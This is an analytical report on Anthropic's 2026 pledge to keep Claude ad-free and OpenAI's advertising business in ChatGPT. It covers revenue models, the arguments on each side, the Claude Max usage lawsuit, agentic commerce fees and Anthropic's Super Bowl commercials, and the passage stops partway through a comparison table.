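# Anthropic's ad-free pledge for Claude and OpenAI's advertising business in 2026

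## What did Anthropic and OpenAI decide about advertising in 2026?

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the AI assistant ChatGPT, made opposite decisions about advertising in early 2026. OpenAI announced on 16 January that it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT. On 4 February Anthropic published its ad-free pledge, a statement that Claude will show no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

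OpenAI created the market for generative AI models when it released ChatGPT in 2022, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). It is still private but plans to go public in 2027, so outsiders know its finances mainly from announcements and leaks. Anthropic, the younger company, was started by seven cofounders in 2021 and had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). It went public in November.

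Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI is also a PBC, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026) gives its full name as OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits everyone. Neither purpose determines whether to sell advertising, and each company cited its mission when explaining its choice.

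### Subscriptions, metered usage and ads

An assistant costs money every time someone uses it, because each answer takes computing power. Companies have three main ways to cover that cost.

With a subscription, a customer pays a flat fee, usually monthly, for more messages or better models than the free version offers. With metered usage, a customer pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Software developers mostly buy access this way, through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. With advertising, the user pays less or nothing, and an advertiser pays for the chance to sell that user something.

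OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of revenue as consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based APIs and advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* also includes e-commerce among OpenAI's plans. The ad-free pledge, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, gives Anthropic's sources as enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions. Both companies offer a free version, which Anthropic funds through its paying customers and OpenAI now funds partly through advertising.

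ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Go costs $8 a month in the US and allows ten times as many messages as Free, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI first tried Go in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, according to Willison's blog entry *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). In a January 2026 announcement with the same title, OpenAI said that Go had reached 171 countries and that it was adding the US and every other market where it offers ChatGPT.

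Go subscribers therefore pay a fee and still see ads. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans see none, and neither do users on the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the OpenAI post that launched the test, said Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. It mentioned no such option for Go, so Go subscribers who dislike ads have to upgrade to Plus or Pro. OpenAI has promised that there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* pointed out that this leaves room for ads on other paid tiers.

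### Separate ads and embedded ads

Ads in an assistant can be separate or embedded. A separate ad is labelled and shown beside or below the assistant's answer, which does not mention it. An embedded ad is promotion written into the answer, whether or not the company discloses it.

OpenAI illustrated its plans with an example of a separate ad. A user asks for ideas for a Mexican dinner party, ChatGPT replies with recipes, and a card marked as sponsored appears below the reply, advertising a bottle of hot sauce from a shop called Harvest Groceries. The recipes would read the same without the card. If ChatGPT had instead included that hot sauce in the list of ingredients because the shop had paid, it would be an embedded ad, even if a note disclosed the payment. A reader can skip the card more easily than the ingredient, since nothing in the recipe marks off the part the shop paid for.

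Some ad formats are harder to classify. In the same announcement, OpenAI described an ad that users could ask questions before deciding whether to buy. Its mock-up showed someone planning a trip to Santa Fe and opening a chat about holiday cottages. The original answer would stay free of promotion, but the ad itself would become a conversation.

The two companies' positions, as they state them, are these.

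Anthropic says that people bring personal matters and demanding work to an assistant, and that ad revenue would give the company reasons to steer or prolong those conversations. It therefore rules out ads in Claude, whether separate from the conversation or embedded in it, and relies on businesses and subscribers for revenue.

OpenAI says ads let more people use capable AI by funding a free plan and a low-cost plan with fewer usage limits. It sells only ads that are separate from ChatGPT's answers, and says they do not affect those answers, a principle it calls "answer independence". It also says advertisers never see users' conversations.

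### The events of 2026

An annualized run rate is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

- 16 January: OpenAI announces that it will test ads in ChatGPT in the US within weeks.
- 4 February: Anthropic publishes the ad-free pledge.
- Early February: Anthropic repeats the promise in a commercial for the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later recalled.
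- 9 February: OpenAI begins the ad test with logged-in US adults on the Free and Go tiers.
- 9 April: Axios reports, from one source, that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030.
- 1 June: Anthropic says it has submitted a confidential draft of its listing papers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).
- 31 August: OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads have reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion.
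- 26 October: Anthropic files its public S-1, with revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares start trading on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest public offering in history, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- 4 December: Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue is running about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

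Anthropic made its pledge 19 days after OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT and five days before the first ads appeared there. Only OpenAI's decision changed a product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called the introduction of ads a major shift for OpenAI and linked it to a wider effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. Claude already had no ads, and Anthropic publicly committed to keeping it that way, writing that Claude would "remain ad-free".

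OpenAI expanded its ads quickly after February. On 26 March it said that it would start pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and on 11 August that it had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, still with ads on the Free and Go tiers only. OpenAI had described the ads as a test in February, but by the end of August it described them as a global platform. It said that tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform by then, and that small and medium-sized businesses brought in a material share of the revenue.

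### Run rates and weekly users

Much of the news about both companies gives revenue as an annualized run rate, which is easily mistaken for money earned. A company calculates its run rate by multiplying its revenue for some period by the number of such periods in a year. If it earns $10 million in one month, its run rate is $120 million. Its actual revenue for the year will be lower if sales then collapse and higher if they keep growing.

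The $1 billion that OpenAI announced in August was a yearly pace, equal to about $83 million a month or $2.7 million a day, not the amount advertisers had already paid. OpenAI said it had reached that pace less than 200 days after launch. Even 200 days at that pace would have brought in only about $550 million, and the ad business started from nothing, so the actual total must have been a good deal smaller. Axios wrote in April that the pilot had "generated $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under two months". That was also a yearly pace, and two months at that pace would bring in less than $17 million.

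In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the ad business had been running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) said that the higher figure might reflect a seasonal peak. Shops spend heavily on advertising that week, and multiplying the week's revenue by 52 assumes that they spend as much all year. Until figures for January and February exist, the $2 billion is probably the better guide to the size of the business.

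Forlini reported that OpenAI's company-wide annual revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, and that the company would not explain how it calculates the number. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI projected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026. The two figures are compatible because the run rate extends the latest pace over a year, while the projection includes the slower months of winter and spring. An ad business running at $2 billion a year supplies about 4% of the $50 billion run rate.

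Anthropic recorded $16.3 billion in revenue from January to June, which Nolan reported was about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. Comparing this with OpenAI's $50 billion doesn't show that OpenAI is three times as large, because OpenAI's figure covers a whole year and reflects business five months later, in a market where a company can grow more than tenfold in a year.

OpenAI reported at the end of August that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, meaning people who use it at least once in a given week. Not all of them see ads. The count includes subscribers on ad-free plans, people who have switched ads off, and people in countries where OpenAI had not yet begun to sell them. OpenAI also said at the start of the test that it would not show ads on accounts whose users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Its August announcement did not include the number of people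 who do see ads, which is the figure an advertiser would most want to know.

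## What did Anthropic promise, and do its reasons hold up?

In the ad-free pledge, Anthropic rules out three things:

- sponsored links beside a user's conversation with Claude
- answers that advertisers have influenced
- third-party product placements that the user did not ask for

The promise about sponsored links covers separate ads. The promises about influence and product placements cover embedded ads, even ones a company might disclose.

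Anthropic objects to ads in conversations with an AI assistant, not to advertising in general. It runs its own ad campaigns, and some of its customers work in advertising. It also credits advertising with driving competition, helping people discover products and paying for free services such as email and social media. Anthropic therefore has to show how conversations with an assistant differ from other places where ads appear.

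### Four arguments against ads in Claude

Anthropic gives its reasons in ordinary prose, but they amount to four arguments, each with premises and a conclusion. One starts from how much people disclose:

1. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and some of it is deeply personal.
2. People who open up like this are easier to influence, and an ad is more likely to strike them as out of place.
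3. Ads in an assistant are therefore worse than ads in a search engine.

As evidence that people disclose a lot, Anthropic cites its own analysis of anonymized conversations, in which "an appreciable portion" concerned sensitive or personal topics. It gives no percentage, so the phrase could mean 3% or 30%. The premise is plausible even without a figure, and some of Anthropic's newer products make it more plausible. Shortly before its stock market listing, the company launched Claude Personal Finance, which tracks users' spending and connects to their bank accounts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), Anthropic emphasized that it would not show ads in these conversations or train models on them. Someone who lets an assistant read their bank statements reveals far more than someone who searches for "cheap loans", and a lender would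 pay well to reach them at that moment.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against ads inside an answer than against ads shown separately. An assistant that knows a user's worries could use them to make a paid recommendation more persuasive. A labelled card below the answer gives a company less of this power, although the company could still choose the card based on the conversation. The remaining objection to separate ads is mostly that they look wrong next to a conversation about debt or illness. A company could address much of that objection by keeping ads away from sensitive topics, if it could recognize those topics reliably.

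Another argument concerns hidden motives:

1. An assistant that earns money from sales has a reason to steer users towards buying something, as well as a reason to help them.
2. Those two reasons sometimes conflict.
3. If the commercial reason shapes the answer itself, the user cannot tell which of the two produced a recommendation.
4. Users of such an assistant would therefore have to second-guess its advice.

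Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no ad revenue would explore possible causes, such as stress, the bedroom or the user's habits, based on what seemed most useful. An assistant with ad revenue would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. If it recommended a new mattress, that might be good advice. Anthropic accepts that helping the user and making a sale will often coincide, but the user has no way to check whether they do in this case. Search results label the sponsored entries and show others beside them for comparison, while a single paragraph of advice does neither.

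This is a strong argument against embedded ads. It does not apply directly to a mattress ad on a labelled card below advice that would have been the same without the ad, because the user knows which part somebody paid for. Under its principle of answer independence, OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers.

Separate ads could still cause the problem indirectly, because a company that sells them earns more from conversations in which some ad fits. A mattress ad fits advice about mattresses better than advice to drink less coffee, even if no advertiser paid for the advice. Whether this affects what the model says depends on whether the company lets ad revenue influence how it trains and adjusts the model, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Anthropic also says that it is still learning how models turn the goals it sets into specific behaviour, and that an ad-based system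 could therefore have unpredictable results.

Anthropic's main argument against separate ads is about engagement, meaning how long people use a product and how often they come back:

1. A company that shows ads beside conversations has a reason to increase engagement.
2. The most helpful answer may be a short one, or one that ends the conversation.
3. Even separate ads therefore reward the company for something other than being helpful.

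This argument works even if every ad is clearly labelled and no ad ever changes an answer. Its weak point is that a longer conversation adds profit only if the extra ads bring in more than the extra answers cost. A subscription business also wants people to come back, because people who stop using a service tend to cancel it. But a flat fee brings in nothing extra when a customer stays for another hour.

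The last argument is a prediction:

1. In products funded by advertising, the incentives to advertise have tended to expand, as revenue targets and product plans came to depend on them.
2. An assistant would probably go the same way.
3. A company that starts with harmless ads is therefore likely to end up with worse ones.

Anthropic names no product in support of the historical claim. If the claim is right, it counts against every kind of ad, since even the mildest would be a step towards the worst. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed evidence. Its ads spread quickly to other countries, which is expansion, but in August they were still separate from the answers, and Anthropic's prediction is about that separation.

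The arguments about engagement and expansion would apply equally to email and social media, where Anthropic considers advertising acceptable. Only the arguments about disclosure and hidden motives are specific to assistants, and both are strongest against ads embedded in answers. To reject a clearly labelled, separate ad in an assistant but accept one in an email service, Anthropic has to combine these arguments and predict that the line between ad and answer will blur until it disappears, and that an assistant's users would not notice. Without that prediction, the case against a separate ad is fairly modest. The ad distracts people who are trying to think, and it gives the company some reason to keep them talking.

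### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic accepts that some ads are less harmful than others, and that more transparent ads, or ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of the problems it describes. It rejects these too, arguing that ad incentives tend to expand, but it offers less evidence for this than for its other arguments.

It also concedes that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". This makes the pledge a decision about Claude alone, so Anthropic cannot consistently use it to show that OpenAI did something wrong. Anthropic also allows that it may need to revisit the approach, and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

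Anthropic acknowledges that forgoing ads has a trade-off, mainly in access. Ads can fund use by people who can't or won't pay. Instead of ads, the company points to training and AI tools for educators in more than 60 countries, national education pilots with several governments, discounts for nonprofits, and investment in the smaller models behind its free version. It also said it might introduce cheaper subscriptions and regional prices where there was clear demand.

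At the end of November, almost ten months later, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* still listed no individual plan between Free and Pro, which costs $20 a month, or $17 a month with an annual subscription. OpenAI's Go plan costs $8 a month and has ads. Someone who can afford $8 a month but not $17 can therefore get more use of ChatGPT than its free plan allows, but is limited to the free plan on Claude.

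### Conflicts of interest without ads

The strongest objection to the pledge is that assistants without ads have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic wrote that when someone asks Claude about running shoes or mortgage rates, its "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". But a company has to earn money from its assistant, and every way of doing so rewards something besides helpfulness.

Metered usage is the clearest case. Anthropic earns about twice as much for the output of a 2,000-word answer as for that of a 1,000-word answer, whether or not the extra words are useful. The sums are larger when Claude works as an agent. If it reads through a company's code and tries repeatedly to fix a fault, each file it opens and each failed attempt adds to the bill. Anthropic's own objection to engagement, that the most useful interaction may be a short one, applies almost word for word to metered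 usage.

In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes put enterprise customers at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and described a shift towards charging by use. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warned that costs can rise quickly for customers who do not manage their usage, and said some organizations had already pulled back.

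A flat subscription creates the opposite incentive. Once a customer has paid for the month, each further answer costs Anthropic money and brings in nothing, so the company has a reason to keep answers short and limits tight. But it also has a reason to want customers to reach those limits, because they may then pay for more. Anthropic tells subscribers that how quickly they reach a limit depends partly on the length of their chats, so a long-winded assistant would use up their allowance sooner.

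Anthropic also meters some of what subscribers get. Pro customers can use the Fable model only by paying with usage credits. In May the company announced a separate pool of credits for paying customers who use agentic tools (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic announces 'programmatic credit pool' as agentic tool use rises*, 2026).

Anthropic has a reasonable reply. Customers who pay for metered usage see the bill, and if it is too high, they can use the model less or try a competitor, as the organizations that Forrester described seem to have done. With an embedded ad, a third party pays to influence someone who never sees an invoice. Advertising can also change what the assistant advises, whereas metered usage can raise the price of the advice. An assistant that profits from long answers might write far too much about sleep, but it would have no reason to recommend a mattress rather than less coffee.

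I would put more weight on that last difference than on the bill, because customers can't see how much of their spending was necessary. Few people could tell whether a coding job that took Claude three hours should have taken one. In a large company, the employee who uses Claude may never see the bill. ChatGPT's users are also free to leave, so that freedom does not set Anthropic apart. And Anthropic has at least one conflict of interest over content, because it has a stake in what Claude tells someone who asks which AI subscription to buy.

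The reply does support the claim that no outside company pays to change what Claude recommends. That is valuable, but it is a narrower claim than "only incentive".

### The Claude Max lawsuit

The reply also depends on customers knowing what they are paying for. Two subscribers to Claude Max, which costs more than Pro, say they did not know and are suing Anthropic over how it marketed the plan.

Karl Kahn, of Washington, DC, began subscribing to Claude in June 2025. According to the *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), filed on 14 June, he upgraded from the Pro plan to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x in April. Quartz (2026) reported that he had moved from casual use to heavy coding. He alleges that one five-hour session on Max 20x used 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, fewer than seven full sessions would exhaust it. The complaint describes a choice between stopping work,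 rationing his use and buying more. Solomon Smith, another subscriber, has since joined as a plaintiff, and the two want to represent Max subscribers as a class.

The dispute is about the phrase "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Anthropic limits use per five-hour session and per week. Max multiplied the session limit by five or 20, but raised the weekly limit by less. The weekly figures in the table are the plaintiffs' calculations for one model, Sonnet 4.

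| Plan | Monthly price | Use per session, compared with Pro | Use per week, compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5x | 3.5x |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20x | 6x |

If those figures are right, customers who upgraded paid more for each unit of weekly usage. The amount of weekly usage included in Pro cost $20 a month on Pro, about $29 on Max 5x and about $33 on Max 20x.

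Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms clearly referred to extra use per session and would not mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It also pointed out that its website disclosed both the weekly and the session limits. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* quotes the company as calling the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception".

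Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the main claims go ahead on 6 November. Tse reasoned in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that customers pay by the month, so they could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much use per month. He called the advertising "plausibly misleading". He found the disclosure about sessions unpersuasive because it was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026).

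Constantin reported that the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived, along with Smith's claim under a California consumer law. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the same law because Kahn had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse also dismissed claims under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims.

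The ruling does not establish that Anthropic deceived anyone. At this stage, a court asks whether the plaintiffs could win if their factual allegations were true. Tse noted that courts rarely dismiss such consumer claims so early. No court has yet tested the figures of 3.5 and six.

Anthropic renamed the Max plans shortly before the ruling, and its price list now includes the weekly multiples. The $100 plan offers five times Pro's usage per session and per week. The $200 plan, now called Ultra, offers ten times Pro's weekly usage, with no session limit for verified accounts. The weekly allowance now rises in proportion to the monthly price.

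The suit is about how Anthropic sold Claude, and nobody in it alleges that Claude's answers favoured the company. It still counts against the idea that a business without ads has no reason to mislead its users, because if the allegations are true, paying customers could not easily tell what they were buying.

### Shopping with Claude

The pledge leaves Anthropic free to earn money from shopping. Anthropic wrote that it was particularly interested in agentic commerce, in which an AI system finds, books or buys something on a user's behalf. Its one condition was that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate every interaction with a third party. The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free* noted that the company was positioning itself against ads while exploring commercial transactions in chat.

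The phrase "initiated by the user" is loose enough to cover conversations that the user starts but in which Claude suggests the company. In April 2026 Anthropic let people connect Claude to consumer services including Instacart, Uber, Booking.com and StubHub. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* said that Claude would now suggest a suitable app during a conversation, including apps the user had not yet installed. If someone asks for help with dinner, Claude may start filling an Instacart cart. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps* observed that the user "doesn't browse or select".

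When several connected apps could help, Claude shows them all and lets the user choose. It also asks for confirmation before it books or buys anything. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* says that the company sells no placements or rankings, and that Claude orders apps by how useful they are likely to be, not by partnership arrangements. If so, an app suggestion is not an ad, because nobody has paid for it. But users have to trust Anthropic's account of how Claude ranks the apps.

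The phrase fits Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced in October, even less clearly. In this app for professionals and small business owners, Claude acts as a "proactive agent" and can buy business supplies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026). An owner who asks an agent to keep the office stocked has initiated the arrangement, but perhaps not each purchase.

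Anthropic also helps shops build sales assistants. In September it released a blueprint, a package of ready-made code that lets a retailer put a Claude-based shopping agent on its own site. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* promotes the blueprint with the company's own figures, claiming that retailers using such agents have seen shopping carts up to 35% larger and customers 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The blueprint includes guardrails against manipulative upselling and invented prices.

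The pledge doesn't cover these agents, since the customer is using the shop's product and presumably knows that the shop is trying to sell things. Still, sellers use the same underlying model that Anthropic keeps free of sales incentives on its own site, and Anthropic advertises how much the model increases their sales.

### Fees and commissions

It is less clear whether Anthropic profits when Claude helps complete a purchase, because the company has neither disclosed commissions nor ruled them out. Anthropic states that Claude takes no payment to recommend a connected app, but does not say whether the company receives a commission if a sale follows. The pledge does not mention commissions either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026) reported that Anthropic's retail blueprint included no payment system, checkout or ads, and left those to retailers and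 their partners.

OpenAI has charged merchants fees on sales made through ChatGPT. When it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, it said it would take a "small fee" from the merchant on each purchase, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later confirmed to Forrester that the fee was 4% for merchants who sell through Shopify, a platform for online shops, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* reported that the charge was due to begin on 26 January 2026 and compared it with the 15% that Amazon typically takes. Merchants had to opt in to sell through AI services that charge a fee, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

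A commission can create the same hidden motive as an ad. Even if every merchant pays the same 4%, the company earns more when its assistant recommends a $200 pair of running shoes instead of a $100 pair. It also earns more when the assistant recommends a shop that pays the fee over one that doesn't. The user sees no ad label, because nobody has bought a placement.

Accounts differ on how much of OpenAI's checkout business remains. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) says that OpenAI shut down checkout inside ChatGPT within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, and now sends buyers to retailers' own sites. According to Pangan's *ChatGPT merchant fees* (2026), OpenAI said in March that merchants could use their own checkout while it focused on helping people find products, but its help page still said in September that Instant Checkout could appear for some products and merchants.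 OpenAI has not published a general rate for its merchant fee.

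## How did OpenAI defend advertising, and how did the two companies argue?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said for years that he disliked advertising but never ruled it out. In 2023 he told US senators that he preferred subscriptions but "wouldn't say never" to ads for people who had no other way to get access, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*. Giving those people access later became OpenAI's main argument for putting ads in ChatGPT.

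### From "last resort" to launch

Altman's best-known remarks on advertising come from a talk at Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024, which Harvard Magazine (2024) covered. He said that he hated ads, that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service, and that he found the idea of mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling". Both phrases appear in DT Next's *For whose sake*, a syndicated New York Times opinion piece.

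At Harvard he also called ads a "last resort". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) recalled that his plan then was for rich people to keep paying for ChatGPT so that people who couldn't pay could use it free, an arrangement called a cross-subsidy.

Altman's tone softened during 2025. In March, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, suggested to him that a company serving billions of consumers has to sell advertising. "I hope not," Altman replied, adding that he was not opposed. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from ads. He was more interested in charging a fee of perhaps 2% on purchases that people found through ChatGPT, without accepting payment for placement. Thompson countered that most people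 won't pay for productivity software, and that they use it more when advertisers pay for it. Ten months later, OpenAI was making a similar argument.

In June, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that he was "not totally against" ads and had bought things through Instagram ads (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT ads could be coming soon says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). But he said that changing ChatGPT's output in favour of whoever paid more would be a "trust-destroying moment" (The Keyword, *Sam Altman says OpenAI may explore ads in ChatGPT*).

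He made the same objection in October in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). If ChatGPT took money to put a worse hotel above a better one, he said, the effect on its relationship with users would probably be "catastrophic". He expected OpenAI to try ads of some kind but did not consider them its biggest revenue opportunity. He also tried to explain why people trusted ChatGPT so much, in terms Anthropic could have used in its pledge almost unchanged. He argued that Google's search ads depend on Google giving less than the best answer, while ChatGPT, which he hoped its users were paying for, at least tries to give them the best one.

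Altman therefore consistently opposed paid answers, but he changed his mind about ads beside the answers. OpenAI may have been planning for those ads before he said so in public. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said in December 2024 that the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising". The Keyword noted that by April 2025 reporters were citing internal documents about making money from free users. One internal document put that revenue at $1 billion for 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*.

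The phrase "last resort" is hard to reconcile with the January 2026 announcement, in which OpenAI called its subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong" and said it believed in a diverse revenue model. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, offers a different explanation, citing leaked documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. If losses drove the decision, "last resort" may have been accurate, but the announcement left out an important reason.

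### The five principles

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, signed the January announcement. It set out five principles for advertising:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission and of making AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they always carry a clear label and stay separate from the answer.
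- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalized ads and clear the data behind them at any time, and there will always be some way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Simo called answer independence the most important. Reports in December 2025 had suggested that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026), but Simo ruled that out in her statement.

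The privacy principle restricts only what advertisers see and leaves OpenAI free to use conversations itself. In February OpenAI said that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Some press coverage missed this distinction. For example, Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) said that conversations would not be used to target advertising.

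OpenAI's long-term value principle addresses Anthropic's argument about engagement, although OpenAI published the principle before Anthropic made the argument. If OpenAI does not train or adjust ChatGPT to keep people talking, it is not acting on the incentive that Anthropic warned about. But the promise covers only time spent, and a company can also pursue engagement by getting people to come back every day.

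OpenAI also gave its promise about time spent less prominence once the ads began. Its February post used the same five headings, but the text under "Long-term value" was now about how ads help people discover products, and it omitted the sentence about time spent. The post's list of what would "always remain true" included independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not time spent. OpenAI did not withdraw the promise, and the post referred readers to the principles the company had already published.

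### Do ads pay for access?

OpenAI's central argument is that ads let people use capable AI when they can't or won't pay for it. Simo wrote that access would determine whether AI "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". Friar made the same case at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). The February post gave a more practical reason, which was that ads help pay for the extensive infrastructure needed to keep the Free and Go tiers fast and reliable.

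ChatGPT had been free for more than three years before it carried ads, so ads did not create free access, but they can let free users use it more. OpenAI already offers ChatGPT without ads to Free users who accept tighter limits. Someone who asks two questions a week loses little by choosing that option. A student who uses ChatGPT every evening and can't afford a subscription might well prefer the extra messages, even with meal-kit ads under some answers.

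The argument is weaker for Go, whose subscribers already pay. They get more messages, image creation, file uploads and memory than Free users. OpenAI sold Go without ads for almost six months before the test began. Perhaps $8 a month doesn't cover the cost of heavy use, but OpenAI didn't argue that in either post.

OpenAI would need about 21 million more Go subscribers at the US price, or roughly 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, to match its pre-holiday ad run rate of $2 billion.

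This calculation makes subscriptions look better than they are. New subscribers would use more computing power than they did on the free plan, and in countries such as India they would pay less than $8. Many of the people most willing to pay have presumably signed up already. A cheaper plan also doesn't help people who can't afford any subscription, unless OpenAI uses the profits from subscribers to fund free use, as Altman proposed in 2024. That gets harder as the number of free users per subscriber grows. Anthropic can fund its free version this way partly because it has far fewer free users than OpenAI.

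OpenAI's case is therefore reasonable if it means ads can fund a more generous free plan. But the company has not committed to spending ad revenue that way. Its mission principle reserves no share for free users, so OpenAI could just as easily use the money to reduce losses or train its next model. The burden of funding ChatGPT has also shifted since 2024. Under Altman's earlier plan, well-off customers paid so that everyone else could use ChatGPT. They still pay, but now they also avoid the ads, while OpenAI sells advertisers the attention of people on the two cheapest tiers.

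### Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic argued against ads in AI with a campaign called "A Time and a Place", four comic films in which human actors play chatbots. Each opens with one word on the screen, "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" or "Treachery", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Anthropic bought some of the most expensive advertising time on American television to show two of them around the Super Bowl on 8 February. Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films* gave the expected audience as 120 million.

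In the 60-second film for the slot before kick-off, a man on a couch asks someone who appears to be a therapist how to communicate better with his mother. The therapist gives ordinary advice, then, in case the relationship can't be fixed, recommends Golden Encounters, a dating site that connects "sensitive cubs with roaring cougars" (younger men with older women). *Anthropic president talks debut Super Bowl ad, future of AI* (Dunn and McCarthy, 2026) quotes the dialogue.

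In the 30-second film shown during the game, a young man at an outdoor gym asks how to get a six-pack quickly. A muscular trainer asks for personal details, as a chatbot might, and promises a tailored plan. He then promotes insoles that help "short kings" stand tall and offers a discount code.

The films Anthropic released online ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The version broadcast during the Super Bowl told viewers that there was a time and place for ads, and that "your conversations with AI should not be one of them". The Verge's *Anthropic’s Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) described this as less directly about OpenAI. Anthropic does not seem to have explained the change. Creative Salon quoted the softer line before the game, so it was not a last-minute edit.

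The new line is gentler towards OpenAI, but its claim is broader. Anthropic had originally said only that Claude would have no ads, and it now said that no AI conversation should have them. In the pledge, Anthropic had accepted that other AI companies might reasonably decide differently.

The commercials also show a different kind of advertising from the one OpenAI had announced.

| | In the commercials | In OpenAI's January plan |
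|---|---|---|
| Where the promotion appears | Inside the answer | Below the answer |
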